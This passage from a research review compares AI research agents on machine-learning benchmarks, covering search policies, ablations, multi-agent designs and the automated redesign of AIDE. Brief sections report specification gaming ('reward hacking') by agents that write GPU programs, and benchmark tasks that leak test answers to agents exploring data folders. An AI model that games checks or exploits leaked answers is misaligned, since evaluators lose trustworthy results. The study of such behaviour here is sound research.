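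AIRA2 addresses this problem and two others. The earlier agents waited for each experiment to finish before planning the next, so on demanding tasks they tested only 1 to 20 programs a day. AIRA2 runs eight workers at once, each with its own GPU, and gives each worker a new parent program as soon as that worker is free. It also replaces the fixed prompts for drafting and debugging with a ReAct loop in each worker, which lets the model inspect data, try small experiments and fix its own errors before submitting a program.

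Before the search begins, the scaffold splits the labelled data once, giving 80% to the agent for training. It scores every program on a hidden 10% and uses these scores to guide the search. The final choice depends on another hidden 10% that the search never uses, so a program can't be chosen just because it overfitted the data that guided the search.

On 30 MLE-bench competitions, AIRA2 beat 81.5% of human entries on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier agent. The comparison was not matched, because the earlier results came from published leaderboard entries and a 24-hour run of AIRA2 uses 192 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that AIRA2 was already ahead after 24 GPU-hours, or three hours of running, so its lead does not depend on extra GPU time, but it may depend on the models AIRA2 used, Gemini 3.0 and 3.1.

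Toledo and colleagues saw validation and test scores diverge and called it overfitting, meaning that the search had tuned its programs to the validation data. With consistent hidden scoring, however, AIRA2 kept improving as the search went on, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that evaluation noise rather than overfitting had caused the earlier decline. If they are right, the comparison of search policies in AIRA needs repeating with cleaner scores, because the original result may be weak evidence about search itself.

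### Six agents with the same code editor

FML-bench is the most controlled comparison of search strategies so far. Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and procedure for running and scoring experiments. The editor makes one model call per change and has no tools. Each agent kept its own search method, prompts and memory, and ran three times on each of the 18 tasks, with 100 steps per run.

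The simplest agent, Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, is a greedy hill-climber. It holds one version of the code, keeps a change if the validation score improves and discards it otherwise. The most complex is version 2 of The AI Scientist, a system designed to automate research from idea to paper. It divides the 100 steps among four stages (a basic implementation, tuning, creative research and refinement), always expands the best program within a stage, and keeps a journal of past experiments for the model to read. Version 1 lists ideas at the start and tests them one after another, without letting the results of one affect the next. OpenEvolve is an evolutionary search with several populations that occasionally exchange their best programs. The other two agents are AIDE and the MCTS version of AIRA.

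The table also includes AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues built after seeing the results of the other six. The last two columns divide the tasks by how easily the agents found improvements, as explained below. These columns show the figures that Zou and colleagues give for the leading agents and, for the rest, averages calculated from their task-by-task results.

| Agent | Search method | Mean improvement | Win rate | Nine dense tasks | Nine sparse tasks |
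|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search in stages | 0.193 | 56.2% | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 56.2% | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search | 0.178 | 49.4% | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 52.8% | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Independent ideas in sequence | 0.132 | 40.4% | 0.231 | 0.033 |
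| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 | 28.4% | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Autoresearch and AI Scientist v2 are effectively tied. Their overall means differ by 0.001, and the published variation between rounds implies a standard error of about 0.01 for most of the agents' means. With errors of that size, AIDE is not clearly behind either of them, but AIRA's gap of 0.06 to the leaders is too large to attribute to chance variation between rounds.

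Two tasks account for most of that gap, however. On a task about protecting training data from privacy attacks, Autoresearch, AIDE and AI Scientist v2 scored between 0.48 and 0.58, while the other three scored below 0.04. Scores also varied widely on a continual learning task, in which a model must learn new digits without forgetting old ones. Without these two tasks, the averages of all six original agents would lie between 0.143 and 0.165. AIRA would still come last. It lost on many tasks, as its low win rate confirms, but often by small margins.

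The 100-step budget may be part of AIRA's problem. MCTS uses some steps to explore branches that look poor, which helps only if enough steps remain to use what it learned. AIRA first beat the baseline at step 16 on average, compared with step 9 for Autoresearch, and made about a third of its gains in the second half of the run. AI Scientist v2 started just as slowly but later gained enough to catch up.

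Scoring noise alone is unlikely to explain AIRA's last place. FML-bench reads and reports every agent's scores the same way and withholds the test data, which removes several faults that Hambardzumyan and colleagues found in the earlier experiments. Some noise remains because training the same program twice can give different results.

### What the shared editor leaves out

Giving every agent the same editor makes the comparison fairer, but then none of the agents runs as its designers intended. Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor, literature search, automated reading of plots, and the averaging of several training runs within a step. They acknowledge that this may understate the agents' full performance.

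The ranking could change too, because some agents lost more of their original design than others. Autoresearch originally ran inside the coding agent Claude Code, following written instructions, which Zou and colleagues turned into a fixed program. Removing repeated training runs may hurt agents whose search depends on accurate scores. AIRA's gains on MLE-bench Lite seem to have come mainly from its operators, so replacing the part that writes the code may have removed some of its advantage. FML-bench is therefore more useful for comparing search methods than for choosing a complete agent.

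The experiment also doesn't show whether the ranking of search methods depends on the model, because Zou and colleagues tried other models only with Autoresearch. Among these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best mean and median improvement. A few large gains brought GPT-5.4's mean close to Gemini's, but its median was much lower. A different search method might well work better for a model with fewer but larger successes.

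### Dense and sparse opportunities

Zou and colleagues attribute the tie between the simplest and most complex agents to differences between tasks. On some tasks, many small code changes improve the score, and a hill-climber does well because it keeps each gain. On others, most changes fail, and progress may require first producing a version that is no better than the current one. A hill-climber discards that version, but a tree search or population-based search can keep and develop it.

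To test this, they measured the density of opportunities in each run:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_{k\in P}\text{imp}_k}{\sum_{k\in P} d_k/d_{\max}}$$

*P* is the set of steps that beat the baseline, and $\text{imp}_k$ is the normalised improvement at step *k*. The distance $d_k$ is how far the code at step *k* has moved from the original, measured with a model that maps similar programs to nearby points, and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance in the run. If two steps beat the baseline by 0.02 and 0.04, at distances of half $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\max}$, the density is the total improvement, 0.06, divided by the total relative distance, 1.5, which is 0.04. The densities were averaged for each task, and the tasks were split at the median, 0.13.

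Autoresearch ranked first of the seven agents on the dense tasks and sixth on the sparse ones. This pattern fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Density is measured from the agents' own gains, including Autoresearch's, so a task on which hill-climbing works well will tend to count as dense. The measure also depends on both how large and how common the gains are. On one "dense" task, training an image classifier under strict privacy limits, three of the six original agents did not beat the baseline on the test data in any round.

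The results on individual sparse tasks are mixed as well. Among the original six agents, Autoresearch came last on four of the nine tasks but first on two. Much of its deficit against AI Scientist v2 comes from one task with coloured digits, where Autoresearch scored 0.067 and AI Scientist v2 scored 0.245. Without that task, the gap on sparse tasks falls from 0.032 to 0.014.

AdaptiveSearch applies the idea without requiring the type of task to be known in advance. It begins as a copy of Autoresearch. If the best score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it switches permanently to a broader search, normally with three branches that start from the best programs so far. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, not just a few different settings. If a branch stalls, later prompts tell the agent to make deeper changes if the code has stayed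 close to the original, or to concentrate on one direction if its attempts have been scattered.

AdaptiveSearch was the only agent in the top two on both halves of the benchmark, but its overall lead of 0.015 is about the size of the error expected from three rounds. Zou and colleagues designed it after studying these 18 tasks, tested it on the same tasks, and used distances from the earlier runs to calibrate its prompts. Besides the switch, it has extra prompting that Autoresearch lacks, which may have contributed to its result. A test on new tasks would be much better evidence.

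### Whether it helps to try different ideas

One argument for broader search is that it stops an agent from spending all its time on variations of one idea. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, examined this using 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, which took 264,000 GPU-hours. They combined six models with AIDE and with AIRA's greedy and MCTS versions. For each run, they recorded which kind of machine learning model the agent planned to train in its first five programs or fewer. They measured the variety by Shannon entropy,

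$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of plans that use architecture *i*. An agent that always plans the same architecture scores zero, and one that divides its plans equally among eight scores 3.

The scaffold affected how varied the agents' first ideas were. With o3, 70% of AIDE's first ideas were gradient-boosted decision trees or convolutional neural networks. For the greedy version of AIRA, a similar share of first ideas covered four kinds of method. Both scaffolds use greedy search, so the difference came from the operators and prompts, not the search policy.

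Agents with more varied ideas also tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and medal rate. But the data form two clusters, and the one with o3 and OpenAI's two open models had more variety and more medals than the one with Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. A stronger model may produce more varied ideas and also write better code, so the correlation could appear even if variety had no effect.

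Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with DeepSeek R1 on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, running each task ten times. They removed the instructions to vary the ideas and their complexity, showed the model its earlier drafts and asked for similar ones. Performance fell under both greedy search and MCTS. This is better evidence that variety matters, although the change also removed the request for more advanced solutions in later drafts, which may also have affected performance. The experiment only reduced variety below its normal level, so it doesn't show that an agent with varied ideas would benefit from more variety.

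Zou and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between variety and success in FML-bench. They grouped the versions of the code in each run by similarity and divided the number of groups by the number of valid steps. The rank correlation between this measure and the final improvement was 0.01. Success correlated very weakly with how far the code moved from the original (0.12) and with whether the changes followed a few consistent directions. In an earlier version of the benchmark, from October 2025, which had only eight tasks, they had found that more diverse exploration went with better results.

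The findings from MLE-bench and the newer FML-bench do not directly contradict each other. An agent in MLE-bench starts each Kaggle task with an empty file, and if all its first drafts use a poor method, it may never recover. An agent in FML-bench starts from working research code and often has to improve a particular method, so it has less to gain from trying a different type of model. The measures also differ. Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted the architectures planned at the start, while Zou and colleagues looked at the code over the whole run. Zou and colleagues grouped the code coarsely, with the 80 or so valid versions in a run falling into only about three to seven groups on average.

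Zou and colleagues also pooled runs from tasks whose typical improvements ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Differences that large between tasks could easily hide a modest benefit from variety within each task. The controlled experiment avoids this problem, so it is reasonably good evidence that varied first drafts help on Kaggle tasks. There is no comparable evidence that an agent should keep varying its approach throughout a run.

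### Letting an AI redesign AIDE

People designed all the search policies above. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that rewrites AIDE automatically. All five researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and one of them, Zhengyao Jiang, also co-authored FML-bench.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on machine learning, algorithm design and agent design tasks. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers model calls and running code. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions of the research agent and proposes a rewrite. The system runs the new version on all the tasks and grades its submissions on hidden data. If the grade beats the best so far, the next rewrite starts from that version.

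The inner agent began as a simplified AIDE and used Gemini 3 Flash throughout. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and ran on Weco's production version of AIDE, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set a new best grade. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production version on the same tasks. Most of the cost comes from running every candidate on every task, and Srikanth and colleagues call further repetitions prohibitively expensive.

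The rise in the grade somewhat overstates the progress, because picking the highest of many noisy grades favours lucky ones. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would typically be about 0.075 above the average, which is as large as the recorded rise. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one failed. This repair was useful, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

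Results on tasks that played no part in the selection are therefore more informative. For these, Srikanth and colleagues used MLE-bench, FML-bench, a set of programming contest problems and a weather forecasting task. The final agent beat the simplified AIDE on all four and matched or beat the production version. However, an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on MLE-bench and weather forecasting.

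These comparisons used three repetitions per task, except for the programming contests, which used ten per problem. The variation that Zou and colleagues recorded on FML-bench suggests that two agents would need to differ by roughly 0.03 for three rounds to distinguish them clearly. The weather result is more convincing, although it covers only one task. Both redesigned versions found the same kind of improvement in every repetition, while the simplified AIDE and the production version each came close at most once.

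Specification gaming, which Srikanth and colleagues call reward hacking, also became less common. They tested the agents on writing fast GPU programs and checked whether the programs were still faster inside real training code. Gaming fell from 55% of cases for the simplified AIDE to 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the production version. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent and the production version differed by just three.

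The final agent's search policy mixes greedy search with exploration. Each draft follows one of five strategies, such as a conservative solution, an aggressive rewrite or a combination of several models, and programs derived from it keep its strategy label. A formula similar to UCT usually picks the strategy, and the agent then improves the best program with that label. Every five steps, the agent instead takes the best program overall and develops it under a different strategy. Like AdaptiveSearch, the policy keeps a strong solution while testing other directions.

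But the rewrites changed much more than the search policy. The simplified AIDE includes the full history of a run in its prompts for drafting and improving, while the final agent includes only a short summary. The summary made the typical prompt about 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on FML-bench, so the agent can make more attempts when cost limits the run.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the redesigned agent was better at redesigning agents. They used the version from step 47 to run the outer loop and compared it with the production version, using three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and they consider the test inconclusive. They also cannot say which of the accepted changes improved the agent. One of them, a rule meant to avoid submitting a program with a lucky score, did not change which program the agent submitted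 in any held-out run.

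## Experiments that add or remove one part at a time

An ablation adds or removes one part of a system and measures how the score changes. Brilliantov and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, ran a long series of ablations on research agents. They began with a bare chat-style scaffold, then tried coding sessions, search strategies, one long session that the model directs itself, and several agents at once. Moving from chat to a coding session gave the largest gain. Most later additions made no measurable difference, and some small ones lowered the score.

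### One codebase and one GPU

They wrote all the parts in the same codebase, each in the simplest version they considered faithful to published systems. Every run had one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory. Unless noted otherwise, the model was GLM 5.2, an open model they hosted themselves.

Most of the ablations used 29 MLE-bench competitions, only five of them from the low-complexity group. For the multi-agent tests, Brilliantov and colleagues chose 14 competitions of moderate difficulty by dropping those that a small model, Gemma 4 31B, could solve and those that a strong model, Kimi K3, could not. They could run each task three or four times at 24 hours per run, and six to ten times at six hours.

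The 29 competitions include the four faulty ones, unrepaired. Three of those four leak test answers, which a coding agent that explores the data folder might find more easily than a chat-style scaffold would. The leaks probably had little effect on the main results. Malena, the single-session coding agent, had a medal rate of 59.4% on these 29 competitions and 62.5% on a set of 30 that included the repaired versions.

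### From chat to a coding session

Brilliantov and colleagues compared their chat-style scaffold with a short coding session that had the same six-hour limit and nearly the same prompt. In the session, the model can open the data files and run small tests before one full training run. It must save its script, its predictions, a validation score and a written description of the design. If any are missing, the scaffold sends the model back to finish.

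GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did much better in a coding session. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B also improved. The preview releases of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, while the final releases gained clearly, though less than GLM 5.2. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that training in tool use explains this pattern better than model size does. They call the effect of the coding session by far the largest they measured, though they plot the comparison without tabulating it. The models still differed widely within coding sessions. GLM 5.2 averaged the 55th percentile and won medals in 36.8% of runs, compared with the 40th percentile and 20.3% for the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

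The chat-style scaffold in this test is weaker than most published ones because it stops at the first valid file and never tries to improve a working solution. Brilliantov and colleagues also compared repeated attempts that together filled six hours, but no attempt could build on an earlier one, whereas AIDE's improve operator builds on earlier solutions. The result therefore measures a coding session's lead over a bare chat loop, and its lead over a chat-style tree search could be smaller.

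Memorised Kaggle solutions probably don't explain the gain. A model that recalled a solution should do nearly as well in chat, where it can write the solution down without exploring the data. Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena's code with 1,350 public solutions and found no suspicious overlap in any of 924,750 pairs of files.

### Four ways to chain the sessions

A 24-hour budget leaves room for several short sessions, so Brilliantov and colleagues tested four strategies for linking them. A chain always continues from the latest session, greedy search builds on the best one so far, and independent restarts share nothing. The fourth strategy, UCB1, is a relative of MCTS that compares all sessions in the tree at once. It picks the session *n* with the highest value of

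$$R(n)=\frac{\text{rank}(n)}{|V|-1}+0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|V|+1)}{|C(n)|+1}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of sessions so far and $|C(n)|$ is the number that have already continued from *n*. The rank is the position, counted from the bottom starting at 0, of the best score that *n* or any of its descendants reached. In a tree of five sessions, the best session with three continuations gets 1.502 and a middling session with none gets 1.504, so UCB1 would narrowly select the middling one.

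In every strategy except independent restarts, the strategy sets the starting point, but the model reads the earlier code and design notes and decides whether to refine the approach or abandon it.

None of the differences between strategies was statistically significant. The largest was UCB1's lead of 2.71 percentile points over independent restarts, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 6.60. Toledo and colleagues had also found no clear advantage for advanced search policies with AIDE's operators. Here the operator is a whole coding session, which is far more capable than AIDE's operators, and the choice of policy still made little difference.

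### One long session

Malena replaces the chain of sessions with one session that lasts the full 24 hours. Its tools include a status tool, which reports the remaining time and hardware load, and job tools, which run commands in the background.

Malena's medal rate was 6.6 points higher than that of greedy search or UCB1, 7.7 points higher than the chain's and 11.9 points higher than that of independent restarts. All four differences were significant, though the intervals for greedy search and UCB1 start at only about half a point. Malena's percentiles were not significantly higher than those of greedy search or UCB1. It won more medals than UCB1 on seven tasks, fewer on three and the same number on the other 19.

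The short sessions in the search tests had neither the status tool nor the job tools, so Malena's greater freedom was not the only difference between them. The table combines the search results with a separate test of Malena's tools on the same 29 tasks. The medal rates for the four search strategies were calculated from their differences from Malena's rate.

| Design | Self-selected percentile | Oracle percentile | Selection gap | Medal rate |
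|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 | 59.4% |
| Malena without job tools | 70.5 | 72.8 | 2.4 | 62.1% |
| Malena without status or job tools | 65.3 | 68.4 | 3.0 | 50.6% |
| Malena with scheduled time reminders | 63.9 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 48.9% |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 | 53% |
| Greedy search | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 | 53% |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 | 52% |
| Independent restarts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 | 48% |

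Without the status and job tools, Malena scored about the same as the search strategies. Removing the job tools alone did no harm, so Malena's advantage over imposed search seems to depend on the status tool, which lets the model check the time. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of time without it. Malena's scaffold reports the remaining time whenever the model ends a turn, but a single turn can last for hours. The model has less need to check the time in short sessions, where adding both kinds of tool raised the medal rate by only 1.1 points, which was not significant.

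Scheduled reminders, by contrast, lowered Malena's medal rate by 10.6 points (interval 3.7 to 17.9). The scaffold sent a brief message at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the budget, and Brilliantov and colleagues think these unexpected messages may distract the model. The loss is larger than any difference they found among the four search strategies.

Malena's advantage also depends on the model. For models other than GLM 5.2, Brilliantov and colleagues compared it only with independent restarts, which had the lowest average score of the four strategies with GLM 5.2. Malena's medal rate was 10.5 points higher with Kimi K3 and 12.8 points higher with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 3.3 points higher with the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, a difference that was not significant. With Gemma 4 31B, its medal rate was 7.9 points higher but its average percentile was 4.0 points lower.

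### Picking the right submission

The best submissions from Malena and independent restarts were about equally good, with oracle percentiles of 71.2 and 71.0. But the submissions they chose averaged 69.3 for Malena and 64.2 for restarts, so nearly all of Malena's lead came from choosing better among its submissions.

A likely reason is that Malena uses the same validation data throughout a run, whereas each restart makes its own split. Suppose one session holds out easy examples and reports an accuracy of 0.90, while another holds out hard ones and reports 0.88. If their hidden-test accuracies are 0.85 and 0.87, the scaffold will submit the first session's solution, which is worse.

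Malena's logs show how much of its earlier work it reuses. In one run, it had to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. Within the first 17 of 80 recorded versions of its code, it settled on a method that turned each photograph into a list of numbers and then looked for the closest known whales. The remaining 63 versions kept this method and changed details such as the image model, the resolution and the threshold for declaring a whale new. All of them could use the same data loading and validation code.

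Brilliantov and colleagues tried three ways to close the gap between the self-selected and oracle percentiles for independent restarts, this time with a 12-hour budget. The ordinary version had a self-selected percentile of 62.6 and an oracle percentile of 68.0, a gap of 5.4 points.

- Strict written rules for validation reduced the gap to 3.8 and raised the self-selected percentile to 63.7, a change well within the noise.
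- A first session that built a simple baseline and a validation split for all later sessions reduced the gap to 2.0. But the oracle percentile fell to 63.3 and the self-selected one to 61.2, perhaps because the sessions then started from the same place and explored less.
- Withholding the answers to one fixed validation set from every session left a gap of 4.5.

The last result counts against the explanation about differing splits, because a common validation set should have made the scores comparable. However, the interval is wide, from 2.4 to 5.9, and withholding data also left less for training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had more success with hidden scoring in AIRA2, but they also used the scores to guide its search, whereas the sessions here were independent.

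### Time limits and memory

Each short session did better with a longer time limit. But when Brilliantov and colleagues combined independent sessions to fill six hours, the results stopped improving noticeably once the limit per session reached three hours. Sessions usually finished much earlier than the limit even when they had 12 hours available.

A stripped-down version of Malena, run with the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached better oracle percentiles when given a larger total time budget. Runs with different limits also had clearly different scores after the same number of hours, even though their prompts were almost identical apart from the stated limit. The model therefore seems to plan its work around the deadline, which fits the finding that removing the status tool hurt performance.

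Memory is also a problem in long runs, and many scaffolds address it with elaborate notes or retrieval systems. Brilliantov and colleagues capped the context of GLM 5.2, which can read a million tokens at once, at 64,000 tokens on ten difficult tasks, with four runs each. Whenever the context reached the cap, OpenCode's standard summary replaced most of it. This happened 9.5 times per run on average and discarded about 76% of the context each time.

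The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0% and the average percentile from 77.1 to 73.5. With 40 runs on each side, that is a difference of three medals, which could easily be chance. Half of the capped runs still won a medal, after an average of 3.25 summaries. A plain summary kept enough information for many runs to succeed, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial loss.

### Delegation, parallel agents and messages

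Brilliantov and colleagues then tested three multi-agent versions of Malena. In the first, a prompt encouraged Malena to delegate work to subagents. The second ran three independent copies on one machine. The third let those three copies send each other messages, which arrived when the recipient's current turn ended. The results come from the 14-task set with 24 hours per run.

| Design | Self-selected percentile | Oracle percentile | Medal rate | Change in medal rate (95% interval) |
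|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena alone | 66.5 | 69.3 | 55.7% | none |
| With delegation | 63.6 | 67.4 | 45.2% | −10.5 (−22.0 to +1.0) |
| Three parallel agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 52.4% | −3.3 (−14.9 to +8.2) |
| Three agents with messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 33.3% | −22.4 (−33.7 to −10.8) |

Three parallel agents raised the oracle percentile by 2.5 points and the self-selected one by 1.3. In a 12-hour test where every design also had the scheduled reminders, the gains from parallel agents were further apart, at 7.2 points for the oracle percentile and 0.9 for the self-selected one.

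Some simple statistics show why. Suppose that *N* submissions have hidden-test scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that validation scores have a correlation $\rho$ with them. Then

$$\text{expected oracle score}=\mu+\sigma a_N,\qquad \text{expected self-selected score}=\mu+\rho\,\sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal values, about 0.85 for three. If $\sigma$ is 8 percentile points and $\rho$ is 0.4, three submissions raise the oracle score by 6.8 points above the mean but the self-selected score by only 2.7. Adding agents increases $a_N$, but if each agent designs its own validation, $\rho$ may be low. The three agents also share a GPU, so each can run fewer experiments.

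Messages made the agents much worse at choosing which submission to enter. The oracle percentile with messages was only 0.7 points lower than for Malena alone, but the self-selected percentile was 7.6 points lower. The agents produced a submission worth a medal in 53.0% of runs but chose one in only 33.3%. An agent that reports an inflated validation score might lead the others to copy its method, or the messages might distract the agents that receive them, as the time reminders seemed to. Brilliantov and colleagues tested neither explanation.

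The harm from messages is the only significant result in the table, and its interval is far enough from zero that chance is unlikely to explain it. In the 12-hour test, messages reduced the medal rate by only 5.2 points, which was not significant. Delegation led to a loss of 10.5 points in one test and a gain of 4.0 in the other. Neither result was significant, so these tests give little reason to expect delegation to help or hurt.

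### What "no significant difference" allows

The difference between parallel agents and Malena alone was not significant, but its interval runs from 14.9 points worse to 8.2 points better for parallel agents. An improvement as large as the 8.1 points that Toledo and colleagues gained with AIRA could therefore have gone undetected.

Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say much about the size of many effects, but they consider the claim that Malena is no worse than the alternatives well supported. That claim is too strong for parallel agents. Showing that one design is no worse than another requires deciding how large a loss would matter and then showing that the interval excludes it. The interval for parallel agents includes a loss of five medal points, so it doesn't support the claim if a loss of that size would matter.

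The interval for delegation extends about 11.5 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about five times as many runs, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Each design would then need at least 16 runs per task, or about 5,400 GPU-hours in total.

Testing parts separately can also miss small gains that add up. In short coding sessions, Brilliantov and colleagues tested a search tool for pretrained models, delegation, validation rules, and a bundle of status tools, job tools and time reminders. Separately, these changed the medal rate by between −0.9 and +2.4 points, and none of the changes was significant. Together, they raised it by 5.0 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.4. This is an exception to the general finding that extra scaffolding did not help a coding agent, but it involved short sessions,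 and similar additions to Malena brought no significant gain.

Less scaffolding also helped sometimes. With the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, cutting the prompt to essential information raised the medal rate of short sessions by 3.6 points and the average percentile by 4.1. Both gains were significant at the 95% level, but the ablations include dozens of comparisons, so a few will pass that test by chance.

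The results also apply only to simple versions of each part. A planner with carefully designed subagents might do better than a prompt that encourages delegation. Brilliantov and colleagues leave more sophisticated coordination to future work.

### Teams that can check their scores

Communication between agents helped in an experiment with reliable scores and more hardware. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on 12 optimisation tasks, including machine learning, GPU programming and formal proofs. Each agent had an isolated workspace and could call a scorer at any time. Agents in a team of ten had no assigned roles but could post and read notes on a shared forum. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

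A team of ten did better than the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks, and its scores were 10% higher on average. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on ten tasks, by an average of 27%. That average gain falls to about 12% without one formal-proof task, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. Adding a manager that assigned the work also made the teams worse.

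In this experiment, the scorer identifies the best submission, so $\rho$ is 1 and there is no selection gap. Agents can also check whether a method from the forum works. They choose when to read the forum, whereas copies of Malena received each other's messages without asking for them. The two experiments also use different models, and with so many differences, their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that communication is more useful when agents can check what they are told, but nobody has tested this by adding a scorer to one setup or removing it from the other.

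Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from long sessions. On a graph node classification task, an agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours, a total of 12 agent-hours, scored 5.4 points more than one agent. Malena's success with a single session may therefore not carry over to weaker models or to settings where each agent has its own machine.

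AIRA2's workers also have a GPU each. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a curve to AIRA2's results and estimate that the best number of workers grows with the square root of the total budget. Doubling the budget would then mean using about 1.4 times as many workers and running each about 1.4 times as long. They warn that this estimate applies to AIRA2's design and not to multi-agent systems in general.

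Adding agents often adds attempts, and the effect of those extra attempts can look like a benefit of collaboration. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a program that trains a small language model. They compared a single agent with three parallel workers and with a team of specialists that edited the same code in turn. The parallel workers improved the program faster than the single agent, while the specialists' code crashed more often. All the designs ran for the same number of rounds, but in each round the single agent could train one candidate and the parallel design could train four, one from each worker and one that merged the best changes. The parallel workers' lead may therefore come from the extra training runs.

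### Supplying the ideas

Some pipelines use a separate agent to think of research ideas before a coding agent implements them. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, tested this on seven competitions from machine learning conferences, which they chose because the problems call for new methods. The agent starts from a working codebase, and its score is the share of the distance between the baseline and the best human entry that it covers:

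$$s'=100\times\frac{s_{\text{agent}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{top human}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o in MLAB, the scaffold that had done worst in Chan and colleagues' MLE-bench comparison. In one variant, they also gave it ideas from a literature-reading agent that used the stronger model o1. In another, they gave it human ideas from leading papers and top competitors' reports. Each score is the best of eight attempts, most of which were limited to 50 steps and five hours.

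| Source of ideas | Rainfall prediction | Machine unlearning | Average of the other five | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself | 47.5 | −18.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Idea-generating agent | 39.4 | 11.8 | −0.3 | 7.1 |
| Humans | 12.3 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that extra ideas do not consistently improve performance. The ranking depends almost entirely on two tasks. Human ideas come last overall because of rainfall prediction, where GPT-4o did unusually well by itself, perhaps because similar solutions are easy to find online. Without that task, the agent would beat GPT-4o alone with either source of ideas. On the other five competitions, no variant did much better than the baseline on average.

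Outside ideas look more helpful in a different analysis of repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it covered at least 5% of the distance to the best human entry, and estimated the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. Good ideas raised this chance, and human ideas raised it more than those from the idea-generating agent. The measure does not depend on how far a success exceeds 5%, so one very high score on rainfall prediction cannot dominate it. For a fixed number of attempts, it made no significant difference whether the agent tried one idea many times or several ideas a few times each.

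The agent may have had trouble implementing the ideas, which would have limited their value. Logs from another model, Gemini, which had the highest average score in MLAB, show that it fixed only 17.2% of the errors that arose when it ran its code. Kenia and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they gave agents the winners' reports in medical imaging. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models in Brilliantov and colleagues' ablations, so a current coding agent might make better use of the same ideas.

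## Specialised research systems against general coding agents

The ablations by Brilliantov and colleagues used simple versions of each part, so a carefully engineered system might still do better. To test this, they ran Malena, their single-session coding agent, against four published research systems with the same models, hardware and time limit. No system won significantly more medals than Malena with any model. But Malena significantly beat all four with only one of the models, and the developers of two of the four report that their systems beat coding agents.

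### What the four systems add

MLEvolve is the oldest design of the four and uses single model calls rather than sessions with tools. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes three main components: a search that shares information between branches, a memory of past attempts, and separate steps for planning and coding. The search uses a version of UCT that explores less as the run goes on, and the model can write a new program that combines the best programs from several branches.

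*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system with no fixed search policy. One model session acts as a manager and calls on specialist sessions to plan, write code or run experiments. The specialists save their plans, logs and results in shared files so that later sessions can pick up the work without a long handover.

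*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Arbor, a system in which a long-lived coordinator keeps a tree of hypotheses. Short-lived sessions each test one hypothesis in a separate copy of the code. The coordinator records each result with a short lesson and passes the lesson up the tree to inform later hypotheses.

ScienceFlow runs one or more workers in isolated workspaces. The workers share their progress between segments of research, and the system can restore a workspace to an earlier state (*ScienceFlow*, 2026).

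### Results on Kaggle competitions

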